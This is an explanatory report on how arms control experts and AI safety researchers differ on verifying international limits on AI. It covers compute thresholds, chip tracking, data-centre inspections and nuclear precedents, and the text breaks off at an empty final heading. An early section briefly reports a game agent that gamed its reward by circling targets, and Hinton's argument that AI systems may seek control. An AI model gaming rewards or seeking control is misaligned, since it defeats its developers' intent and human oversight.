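# Where arms control experts and AI safety researchers disagree on verification and trust

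## The two communities and the words they share

In arms control, states agree to limit the weapons they develop, build, deploy or use. These limits can rest on a treaty, custom or a tacit understanding, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study by Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. AI safety is a younger field that studies how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including catastrophe. The two fields overlap because some AI safety researchers want rival governments, above all the United States and China, to agree on limits to advanced AI. Each side would need a way to find out whether the other is complying, a problem arms control has faced since 1946.

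Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. Monitoring means collecting the data used to make that judgment. Photographing a missile base from orbit is monitoring, and concluding from the photographs that a rival has stayed under its limit is verification.

### Where the experts come from

Arms control experts have typically worked for foreign ministries, armed forces, weapons laboratories or inspectorates. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026), who wrote *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, a report from a Vienna research centre, are a fair sample. Nikolai Sokov helped negotiate nuclear treaties for the Soviet and then the Russian foreign ministry. Laura Rockwood was the main drafter of the 1997 protocol that gave international nuclear inspectors wider access. Adam Bernstein developed detection technology at US national laboratories, and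 Michael Edinger was a missile operations officer before joining the State Department.

Several failures shaped this community. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, and delegates argued about where inspectors could go until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. In the early 1960s the two countries wanted to ban all nuclear tests but could not agree on the number of on-site inspections, so they banned only the tests that each could detect from afar. Mayhew and colleagues conclude from these cases that no single measure is a "golden key" and that methods have to back one another up.

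Most AI safety researchers come from machine learning, but a good number are philosophers, economists or policy analysts. They work in universities, non-profits and government institutes, and many work for the companies that build AI systems. In *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, McNamara (2024) contrasts nuclear scientists, who worked on government programmes, with AI's expert networks, which are closer to commercial interests.

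### What an AI agreement would limit

Developers make an AI model in a training run. They feed the model enormous amounts of data while a program adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to improve its outputs. The largest runs occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Compute is the computing power this takes, measured in chips or in arithmetic operations. A compute threshold is the number of operations above which an agreement would require developers to declare a run, accept monitoring of it or not carry it out. When the run ends, the weights are a file, and anyone who obtains the file can copy it. The chips are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses, or both harmless and dangerous ones.

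Misalignment means an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend. In a mild case from 2016 that became a standard teaching example, OpenAI researchers rewarded an agent for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle a lagoon hitting the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. The worry is about far more capable systems. Geoffrey Hinton, a leading AI scientist who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers, argues that almost any task is easier with more power, so a system may seek control to help it complete whatever task people gave it. McNamara, who reports the argument, adds that other experts see little hard scientific evidence of a threat to human existence.

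### How states check the existing treaties

Bilateral nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow mainly counted delivery vehicles (missiles, submarines and bombers), because a warhead in storage cannot take part in a surprise first strike. The agreements of 1972 relied entirely on national technical means, the satellites, sensors and intelligence that a state uses to monitor another without its help. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 added on-site inspections, and START I in 1991 had a 74-page inspection protocol. By then, each side declared every limited item from its entry into service to its destruction, and the other side checked a sample. Under New START, in force from 2011, each side could deploy 1,550 strategic warheads. Edward Ifft, writing in the European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty* (2026), says there were up to 18 inspections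 a year by each side and about 2,000 notifications a year, nearly all classified. Satellites can find silos, submarines and bombers, but the count of deployed warheads is less reliable without inspectors. A standing commission dealt with disputes. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the US negotiating team, calls it "an all-important mechanism" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*.

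International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards cover civilian nuclear material, chiefly in states that have renounced nuclear weapons under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). A state declares its material and facilities. Inspectors measure and sample the material, and leave seals and cameras to monitor it between visits. Until 1991, in practice the agency checked only what states had declared. The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme that year exposed the weakness of this approach, and the 1997 protocol gave inspectors more information and access to places beyond the declared sites. Inspectors have since had to check that a declaration is complete as well as correct, and completeness is much harder to check. After dismantling its bombs, South Africa gave the agency access "any time, anywhere" so that inspectors could reconstruct the whole programme.

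The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans a whole class of weapon and also applies to civilian industry. States declare the relevant facilities. Inspectors confirm the destruction of stockpiles, make routine visits to check that declared plants are not producing weapons, and investigate reports of use. A party that suspects production at another site can request a challenge inspection there. Cost and disruption limit this work, and Mayhew and colleagues note that regular inspections generally take place no more than three times in ten years.

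The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no verification system. Wan, Tefera and colleagues recall in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (2026) that major powers blocked a protocol in 2001 that would have created one. Reporting remains voluntary. A working group's seven subjects for the 2027 review conference include compliance and verification, but in September the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reported that delegates had only five negotiating days left to finish. Wan and colleagues fear that military AI will follow the same path, because developers can build it on civilian hardware and turn a logistics model into a targeting one.

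### Arms control in 2026

Strict checking was always the exception. Wan and colleagues sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by their level of oversight and found that nearly 40 per cent had none. They counted 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The study was produced in a two-day research sprint, and some of its categories look loose. For example, it lists the SALT agreements of the 1970s among the achievements of independent inspection, although they relied only on national technical means. The decline after the 1990s is still hard to dispute.

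The United States and Russia halted New START inspections in 2020 because of COVID-19. Russia refused to resume them in 2022, and in 2023 it also stopped exchanging data, citing the war in Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026, leaving US and Russian strategic weapons without a treaty limit for the first time since 1972. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* calls it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will visit one another's territory soon.

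Multilateral arms control is doing little better. In May the NPT's review conference failed to agree on a final document for the third time running, largely because of a dispute between the United States and Iran, as Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) describes. On 19 November Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limits on arsenals, according to Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), though in his accompanying remarks Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia first make deep cuts. AI safety researchers are therefore borrowing from arms control at a low point for the field.

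### How AI researchers use the nuclear analogy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover four areas: the early governance of a transformative technology, international strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Hatz's main finding is that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it provides terms for discussing deterrence and stability, makes radical proposals thinkable, and yields warnings. For instance, Toby Ord concludes from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that even wartime secrecy would not keep rival AI teams far behind, so developers should not put off safety research until powerful AI is close.

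Verification divides these works more than anything else. Several stress that AI is hard to verify because it is software, changes fast and is spread across many private developers. Mauricio Baker replies that states could reduce these difficulties to a level nuclear inspectors have already handled by focusing on chips and preparing the methods early. Girish Sastry and colleagues likewise treat chips as the counterpart of uranium and plutonium, because chips are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain. They concede, however, that chips emit no radiation for a detector to find, and that nothing in the nuclear field corresponds to a finished model that someone can copy.

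### Four words with two meanings each

Some apparent disagreements are only about vocabulary.

| Word | Usual sense in arms control | Usual sense in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Judging whether a party is keeping an agreement | Proving or testing that a program meets its specification |
| Safeguards | Accounting and inspection that detect the diversion of nuclear material | Filters, refusals and access rules that stop people misusing a model |
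| Control | Restraint that states negotiate over weapons | Techniques that stop an AI system doing damage even if it works against its operators |
| Safety | Preventing accidents with reactors or warheads, as distinct from theft or attack | Preventing serious harm from AI, whether through accident, misuse or misalignment |

A company that tests its model's safeguards has done verification in the engineer's sense, but a rival government learns nothing from the test about whether the company kept to a compute limit. The phrase "AI arms control" is also ambiguous. Scharre and Lamberth use it for limits on military applications such as autonomous weapons, while many AI safety proposals would restrict the training of the most capable general-purpose models, whoever owns them.

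### Camps on both sides

Arms control experts disagree about whether verification requires trust. Mayhew and colleagues hold that parties verify because they do not trust each other, and that verification can build trust later. Wan and colleagues think strong verification requires mutual trust at a moment of shared vulnerability. CNAS is closer to Wan and colleagues, arguing that arms control needs some trust and is hardest to get when states need it most. New START gives some support to each view. Its inspections ran for nine years between governments that had little trust in each other, but they did not resume after relations broke down over Ukraine.

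They also differ on what to do next. Ifft wants any new agreement to revive something like the New START inspections. The Federation of American Scientists has turned to "cooperative technical means", in which states would check each other with national or commercial remote sensing instead of sending inspectors. Wan and colleagues want willing states to write a treaty on autonomous weapons without waiting for the major powers, as states did with cluster munitions in 2008.

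The AI side is at least as mixed, judging by the works in Hatz's review. Baker and Sastry are among those who put their hopes in hardware. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues rely on deterrence, arguing that a state that seeks dominance through superintelligent AI should expect rivals to attack the infrastructure it depends on. Cullen O'Keefe proposes a club of states that regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits and deny outsiders essential inputs. Other writers who doubt that formal verification will work, including Matthijs Maas and Edward Geist, look to norms, expert networks and confidence-building measures. These measures are steps short of a binding limit, such as a hotline or a notification, that lower the risk of misreading a rival.

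Several of these people belong to both communities. Hatz works at a nuclear disarmament centre in Uppsala and writes on AI governance, Baker's study of AI treaties is about nuclear verification, and Scharre and Lamberth used the history of arms control to judge the prospects for military AI. The contrast between the communities is based on what such people have published, not on a poll of their colleagues. The 43 works in Hatz's review cannot replace a poll either, because the review included only works that engage with a nuclear case and recommend something for AI. That leaves out critics who dismiss the comparison in a magazine article.

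Six disagreements remain once the vocabulary is clear:

- The access that proves compliance can also reveal secrets an adversary could exploit, and experts differ on how far technical devices can ease this transparency-security trade-off.
- Proposals from AI safety researchers tend to count chips and operations, while sceptics doubt what such a count proves when the same hardware serves civilian and military work alike.
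- Arms control negotiators settle for "sufficient confidence", which may be too little if one undetected training run could bring breakout, the move to a dangerous capability before others can respond.
- Arms control directs its suspicion at the rival state, and AI safety researchers direct theirs at the AI system as well.
- Some want confidence-building measures and track-two dialogue (unofficial talks between experts from different countries) to come before binding limits, and others fear that AI is moving too fast for that order.
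- There is no agreement on who should inspect, or on what should happen to a state or company that breaks the rules.

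## The AI safety case that states can verify limits on computing power

Many AI safety researchers believe that states could verify compliance with a limit on advanced AI if they wrote it in terms of computing power. The chips for a large training run are much harder to move unnoticed than model weights, which are easy to copy, or algorithms, which a departing employee can remember. Only a handful of companies can make these chips, and those needed for one large run together draw as much electricity as a town. This reasoning underlies the comparison of chips with uranium and plutonium.

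The independent scientists behind the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* give five reasons for choosing compute:

- It is necessary. The amount that developers use to train frontier models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade.
- It is detectable, because large clusters of chips sit in data centres, which are easier to monitor than data or algorithms.
- It is excludable. Anyone can copy an algorithm, but a government can withhold a physical chip. The board adds that this makes compute contested, since some countries already restrict exports.
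- It is quantifiable, for example in operations per second, memory or the number of linked devices.
- It is concentrated. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips.

The board chose compute partly by elimination. Ideally an inspector would examine the model itself, but researchers do not yet understand a model's inner workings well enough to prove anything about them to a rival.

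The concentration of the chip supply chain probably matters most, because it leaves few places to watch. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that only ASML makes the lithography machines for the most advanced chips and that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory. Monitors at a few dozen sites could count nearly every new AI chip. The nuclear parallel is closest here. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that IAEA inspectors focus on nuclear material because obtaining it is the hardest step in building a bomb.

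### How much hardware a large run takes

By a rough calculation, a training run of 10^26 operations that lasts 90 days needs about 32,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of account. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. If the run achieves 40 per cent of that, each chip performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days. At 1.4 kW for each chip with its share of servers and cooling, the site draws about 45 MW. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s would take about eight years to complete the same run.

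Newer hardware changes these figures substantially. Nvidia's B200 is more than twice as fast as the H100 in the 16-bit arithmetic assumed above, and its speed doubles again in the less precise 8-bit arithmetic that developers can use for much of a run. The table assumes 2 kW for each B200.

| Chip and arithmetic | Peak operations per second | Chips for 10^26 operations in 90 days | Power | Time for 1,000 hidden chips |
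|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 1 × 10^15 | 32,000 | 45 MW | 8 years |
| B200, 16-bit | 2.25 × 10^15 | 14,000 | 29 MW | 3.5 years |
| B200, 8-bit | 4.5 × 10^15 | 7,000 | 14 MW | 21 months |

The answer depends even more on where an agreement sets its compute ceiling. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for controlling AI hardware, four of which cap training at levels ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The owner of 1,000 hidden H100s could exceed a ceiling of 10^24 in a month. The figure of eight years therefore holds only for a high ceiling and an older chip.

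### Checking a declared data centre

Inspection would start from a declaration, as it does in nuclear safeguards. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which AI companies and cloud providers declare which large clusters they own and what they have run on them. A verifier, which could be a rival government or an international body, then tests the declaration in several steps.

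Inspectors can count the chips in a data center and compare the total with the declared number. They can also check the building against its plans to rule out hidden rooms, as IAEA inspectors do at nuclear plants, and leave tamper-evident cameras to detect any removal of chips between visits. This takes access and staff but no new technology. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) say that states could begin such inspections immediately.

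Between inspections, a chip could confirm its location by answering signals from servers at known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 km away. The weak point is the secret key that the chip uses to sign its reply, because an owner who extracts it can answer from somewhere else. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates on-site inspection as established but invasive, and timing checks as novel but not invasive. The paper deals immediately with enforcing US export controls, which would test these methods before a treaty depended on them.

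**Measuring power and network traffic.** Sensors outside the chips record their power draw, temperature and electromagnetic emissions. Baker and colleagues list three signs of undeclared work: the declared jobs seem unnecessarily slow, the chips use more power than those jobs need, or the detailed pattern of the readings is wrong. Network taps sample the data that passes between machines. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a method that records traffic at the link between the data centre and the outside world instead of tapping each machine.

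States could also limit network speed. Chips that train a model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions need to send out only text. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips in blocks of, say, 128, with fast links inside each block and very slow ones between blocks. The owner could still serve customers but could not train a large model efficiently, and inspectors would not need to see any code. Scher and Thiergart expect this to require only minor changes to existing technology.

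To let a verifier check its declared work, a developer can save snapshots of the model during training, together with the code and data that led from each snapshot to the next. The verifier then reruns randomly chosen stretches of the training on separate, trusted machines. If the results roughly match, the developer probably did the declared work. A dishonest developer might still fabricate a record of calculations that never took place, so the verifier also needs tests for forgery, which are unfinished. The trusted machines also need a building that both sides can secure, to keep the developer's secrets from leaking.

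A chip can do only so many operations in a day, so the verified jobs should account for nearly everything the site could have done. Baker and colleagues call this check compute accounting. For example, suppose an agreement requires approval for any run above 10^25 operations. A site with 20,000 H100s can perform about 6.2 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. If its verified jobs total only 4 × 10^25, the unused capacity is enough for two unapproved runs, and the owner would have to explain the gap. However, measurements from outside the chip are imprecise, and a 5 per cent error at this site would cover about 3 × 10^24 operations. That is tolerable with a threshold of 10^25 but not with one of 10^24, because the error could then hide an unapproved run.

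### Finding an undeclared one

None of this works against an undeclared site. Scher and Thiergart would look for missing chips rather than secret buildings, because the chip supply chain is narrow and developers are learning to spread one training run over several sites. A verifier would track every new chip from the factory to installation and eventually destruction, inspecting a random sample along the way.

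The chips already in circulation are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving on the order of a million. That is enough for about thirty clusters of the size in the H100 example, although a chip without a known owner is not necessarily in a secret data centre. Knowing who owns a chip also does not show where it is. Epoch AI had located facilities holding only 15 per cent of the chips, but it looked only for large sites and used public sources alone.

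Satellites can identify the largest sites by their cooling equipment, without anyone's permission. A facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW and needs an array of cooling towers or large chillers that would be unusual on an ordinary building of its size. At 1,000 chips, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, an image classifier identified every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their detection limit is based on this single open study and that intelligence agencies may do better. If the limit is about right, the owner of a site just below it could still finish a run of 10^26 operations in nine and a half months.

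Electricity records help for the same reason and fail at about the same size. A data centre draws steady power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Deliberate concealment weakens every method. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea only with great difficulty, because large training runs need so much hands-on maintenance. But it rates a converted mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building as an easier hiding place.

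People may be the best source of evidence of violations. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google 1,254 to Gemini, and those lists leave out most of the builders, suppliers and maintenance staff. Any of them could report a violation, reveal it by accident in an interview or talk to a foreign intelligence service. IAEA inspectors have often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues admit that nobody knows how reliable such sources would be. A government could confine a secret project to a few closely watched people, and it will need fewer of them as AI takes over more of the engineering.

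Finding hidden capacity is the weakest part of the case, and Koopmanschap and Barten found that the eight proposals gave more attention to controlling known sites. They still think states could track new production and monitor declared sites under most thresholds, though in the worst case that would mean halting a factory or cutting the power to a data centre. Their assessment covers only technical feasibility, not sovereignty, law or commercial resistance.

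### What the nuclear record supports

Baker examined the record of nuclear verification to judge whether AI would pose harder problems. The study covers treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, US-Soviet and US-Russian arms limits, and bans on nuclear tests. In each group, the strongest widely used system has had no known major failure and detected the few known attempts at serious cheating. Weaker earlier systems did fail. Before the 1990s, the IAEA's system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, although the weapons programmes behind them were all exposed or ended before they produced a bomb. The record is encouraging but limited, because it contains few attempts to cheat and cannot include any that remain undiscovered.

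The negotiations were as important to the study as the technology. Baker identifies three obstacles AI inspectors would face and looks for a nuclear case in which governments accepted something at least as difficult.

Secrecy is one obstacle to verification. Owners may not want to reveal where their data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Owners may also fear spies among the inspectors, so Baker proposes developing inspection methods that protect private data. Having foreigners near sensitive equipment would still carry some risk, but states accepted that risk in the nuclear case.

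The next obstacle is cost. Baker roughly estimates that inspections would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards, or less, if the rules cover only compute-intensive development in data centres. The estimate would not hold if developers could do the same work on ordinary consumer chips.

The last obstacle is the lack of precedent. The strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA began with research reactors and later covered all of a state's nuclear facilities. US-Soviet inspections began with intermediate-range missiles and were later extended to long-range ones. Baker therefore wants states to build a limited system for AI early, with powers they can extend quickly after a scare, as they did with nuclear safeguards after discovering Iraq's secret weapons program.

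Baker's optimism about AI treaties depends on developing secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data, and on setting up an initial system that can grow. Neither existed in 2023, and Baker did not say when they would. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, has since extended the comparison by examining the IAEA's tools one at a time.

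### Six layers of evidence

Two years later Baker and four co-authors produced a much more detailed design, using published research and 18 expert interviews. It covers only large-scale work, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Baker and colleagues divide the task into four claims that a verifier must confirm:

- The developer did the work it declared.
- That work followed the rules.
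- Known data centres did no other large-scale work.
- No large hidden clusters exist.

A cheater will target whichever claim is easiest to fake, so the design has six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle confirm all four claims.

| Layer | What it would do | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of the code and data behind each model | Early versions from Nvidia, Google, Huawei and others | Features that a hostile state cannot break, perhaps in millions of new chips |
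| Network taps | Compare traffic between chips with the declared work | Taps that see part of the traffic | Taps that see all of it, and software to interpret the results |
| Sensors and reruns | Compare power use and repeated calculations with the declared work | Research methods for reruns | Tests for forged records, models of expected power use, sealed server cases |
| Whistleblower programmes | Give staff a safe, narrow way to report violations | Precedents in other fields | Protection against state pressure |
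| Interviews | Expose inconsistencies in what staff tell inspectors | Precedents in other fields | Evidence that they would work against trained liars |
| National intelligence | Collect human, cyber and signals intelligence | Working agencies | Findings that other countries can check |

The layers that rely on people are nearly ready, but their reliability is uncertain. The technical layers could be more precise, but a determined state could probably get round them today. Chip security has a poor history. In 2020 researchers, including a graduate student using a laptop, broke a certified Intel security module, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's related technologies. If existing chips cannot meet the standard, states might have to replace them, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Some taps and sensors avoid this problem because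 technicians can add them to existing machines.

In a small pilot, the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined used chip security features to run confidential safety tests. All the participants were co-operating, but a treaty would have to work even when a government, its chip designers and its AI companies are all trying to deceive the inspectors. Baker and colleagues found that the specific problems they list were getting little or no research in early 2025. They say only that states could "eventually" verify compliance this way, and give no timetable.

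### How long it would take

The best-known estimate comes from Oxford, where Harack, Trager and colleagues analysed several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). They concluded that states could verify many of these agreements without speculative advances in technology, though some would need heavy investment and others only existing hardware. They think states could verify rules on AI in data centres "within a few years" if governments make a serious effort. One version needs simple, single-purpose monitoring devices in the data centres and a jointly verified facility that can run checks on private data without revealing it. They are much less hopeful about detailed rules for mobile devices that contain AI, especially weapons, because few armed forces would let a rival examine them.

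Scher and Thiergart are more cautious about most of the technology but suggest that an agreement could start sooner. They write that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed need years of research and development. An exception is one version of a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip, records what the chip does and resists tampering. They think engineers could design and test it in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Until such devices are ready, states can give inspectors more access instead, for instance by letting them stay in the data centres. An agreement could therefore start soon, but only between governments willing to accept very intrusive inspections.

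Specialists disagree widely about hardware checks. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that the most optimistic expect them to take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, while the most pessimistic consider checks that satisfy rival states a "total impossibility". The board suggests beginning with self-reporting and cryptographic audit trails.

These assessments are less independent than they look, because they come from a small group of people who have thought hard about the problem and broadly agree with each other. Brundage co-wrote both Baker's six-layer design and the Oxford report. Scher co-wrote the Oxford report and the study with Thiergart, and both men joined Baker, Harack and Trager at the roundtable that informed the UN board. The Oxford estimate also assumes a serious effort. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten still described the methods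 for controlling known sites and tracking new chips as unfinished proposals.

### A halt or a floor

People who agree that states can verify limits on compute want very different things from an agreement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that has long warned about misalignment, has published a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Scher and colleagues want a coalition led by the United States and China to stop progress towards AI that far exceeds humans at every mental task, because they believe such a system would probably be misaligned and could cause human extinction. The halt might last for decades, until researchers had a long record of solving alignment problems.

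The draft treaty bans training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs are unrestricted. DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, with about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the treaty would prohibit new runs of a size that is already routine. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40 per cent utilisation, they would need about five years to reach the 10^24 ceiling, but only 18 days to reach the 10^22 threshold for approval and monitoring.

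The coalition would locate existing chips through sales records, mandatory reports, intelligence, electricity data, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to monitored chips, and tamper-resistant devices could later replace some inspectors. The draft also restricts research that would make training more efficient, because better algorithms would make the limit on computing power less effective. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explains that checks on chip use would help enforce those restrictions only at sites that inspectors know about.

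The low ceiling makes hidden sites much harder to find. About 320 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in 90 days while drawing less than half a megawatt. Satellite detection becomes reliable only at 10 MW, so the coalition would depend on chip records and human sources. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would also give up useful AI capabilities and the US lead, and that it could leak sensitive information. They also accept that leaving the chips in existence shortens the time a state would need for breakout if it openly abandoned the treaty. They say that the political will for a full agreement does not exist and propose to build up to one in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures.

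Miles Brundage, who works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, proposes common minimum standards for AI development instead of a halt. His proposal is a chapter in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a volume from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Companies and countries would keep competing to develop AI, but they would maintain human oversight of AI systems, protect the most capable models from theft, and stop AI from helping people make weapons of mass destruction. Verification would draw on the practice of the IAEA and the chemical weapons inspectors. Access to advanced chips would be one of the rewards for taking part.

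Brundage is also more relaxed about gaps in verification. He expects that inspectors could never check every small AI system, so he concentrates on the frontier and suggests a security standard might cover only the five to ten most capable projects. Compute accounting would reduce "dark compute", his term for capacity whose use nobody has explained, to an acceptable level without eliminating it. He still considers the work urgent, because past arms control agreements took years of negotiation and research, and he predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people.

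Brundage's plan requires a much less thorough search for hidden sites than MIRI's, because frontier projects are large and hard to conceal. But inspectors inside the sites would have more to check. Chip counts and power readings can show that a training run was too big, but not whether people still oversee the resulting system or whether thieves could copy its weights. Brundage also doubts that signals visible from outside will reveal whether a data centre is doing civilian or military work. Inspectors would need to examine the software as well, with the owner's consent, to determine that.

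## The arms control case that AI resists inspection

Governments may refuse to let a rival's inspectors examine their software, even when both sides would gain from a limit. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, offer a general theory of such refusals. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, and rivals could reach the same balance of power for less money if they agreed to arm less. Fear of secret cheating does not fully explain why they rarely do, because a state can prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect. But inspection thorough enough to expose cheating may also show the rival how to win a war.

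Some American critics of arms control expect China to cheat on any AI agreement, but Coe and Vaynman's argument does not depend on this. Even a hostile state would gain nothing by cheating if monitors would catch a violation at once, so an agreement depends on whether states can tolerate monitoring that effective.

### A floor and a ceiling for access

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may secretly arm, and its rival can respond with war, sanctions or a build-up of its own. A deal saves both of them these costs. One state agrees not to arm, and the other offers it better terms on whatever they are disputing. The rival can withdraw those terms only once it discovers cheating. Leaving aside the discount that states apply to future gains, compliance pays when

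S × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors detect an attempt that has not yet succeeded. G is the gain from the new weapons, k is the cost of trying, and S is the largest reward the rival can offer for compliance.

Deterring cheating therefore requires a minimum chance of detection, which rises with the temptation to cheat. Suppose an attempt costs 1 and has a 10 per cent chance of success, the weapons would be worth 30, and the reward for compliance is 10. Cheating then has an expected gain of 2, and an 11 per cent chance of detection in each period is enough to deter it. If the weapons would be worth 60, the minimum rises to 44 per cent.

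There is also a limit to how much access the inspected state can safely allow. As inspectors see more, their government learns more about the other side's forces, and at some point it would gain more by attacking than by keeping the deal. Suppose the inspected state can safely allow at most a 30 per cent chance of detection. A deal is then possible if the weapons are worth 30. If they are worth 60, the minimum access the inspecting state needs is more than the inspected state can safely allow, so no level of access satisfies both.

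If inspectors could learn only whether a state was complying, the state could safely accept any amount of inspection. Coe and Vaynman show that a deal would then always be possible, however tempting the weapon, which is why several AI safety proposals try to hide everything else from inspectors by technical means. Verifying compliance takes more inspection when weapons are small, quick to build or similar to civilian goods. States can safely accept less inspection when they are secretive or when the weapons share a site with other secrets.

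Their starkest case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, and the United States took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. The office that had concealed the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, who lived in the palaces that inspectors wanted to search. His fears for his safety were reasonable, because the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him.

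Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not aircraft or armies. Limits on aircraft and armies would have required inspectors, and the British Admiralty worried that inspectors would find some war stocks at "a dangerously low level". The arms races that Coe and Vaynman examine, including the Cold War, account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off therefore arose in very important cases, though it did not necessarily cause all of that spending.

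### Why AI falls in the dead zone

The trade-off is much worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe's 2023 study of weapons since the sixteenth century, traces the difference to two properties.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop it, where they deploy it and how fast they can convert it. If distinguishability is low, inspectors have to get closer. Integration is how deeply a technology is built into a state's economy and armed forces. If integration is high, inspectors who get close will see a great deal that has nothing to do with the agreement. The two properties give four combinations:

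| Technology | Distinguishability | Integration | What states agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles since 1970 | High | Low | Limits that satellites could check, with inspections added later |
| Nuclear technology | Low | Low | Intrusive inspections of civilian plants |
| Warships | High | High | Limits on tonnage and guns, checked without inspectors |
| Space technology since 1970 | Low | High | No ban on anti-satellite weapons |

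Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination the "dead zone". Washington and Moscow tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to restrict anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted the US Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove they would not use it as one. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections might disclose information at "an unacceptable risk".

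Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to have both problems. The signs that a system is for military use will be hidden in its code, so inspectors would need access to its inner workings. Many weapons and commercial products will use the same methods, so a government would fear that opening one system to inspectors would expose others.

Vaynman and Volpe cannot test this forecast directly with their data. Their study covers 24 technologies, all of them weapons or the platforms that carry weapons, and leaves out enabling technologies such as electricity and microprocessors. They point out that states have had little to gain from limiting those. If governments came to see advanced AI as dangerous in itself, they would have a reason to limit it that they never had with electricity.

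### Missile silos and fermenters

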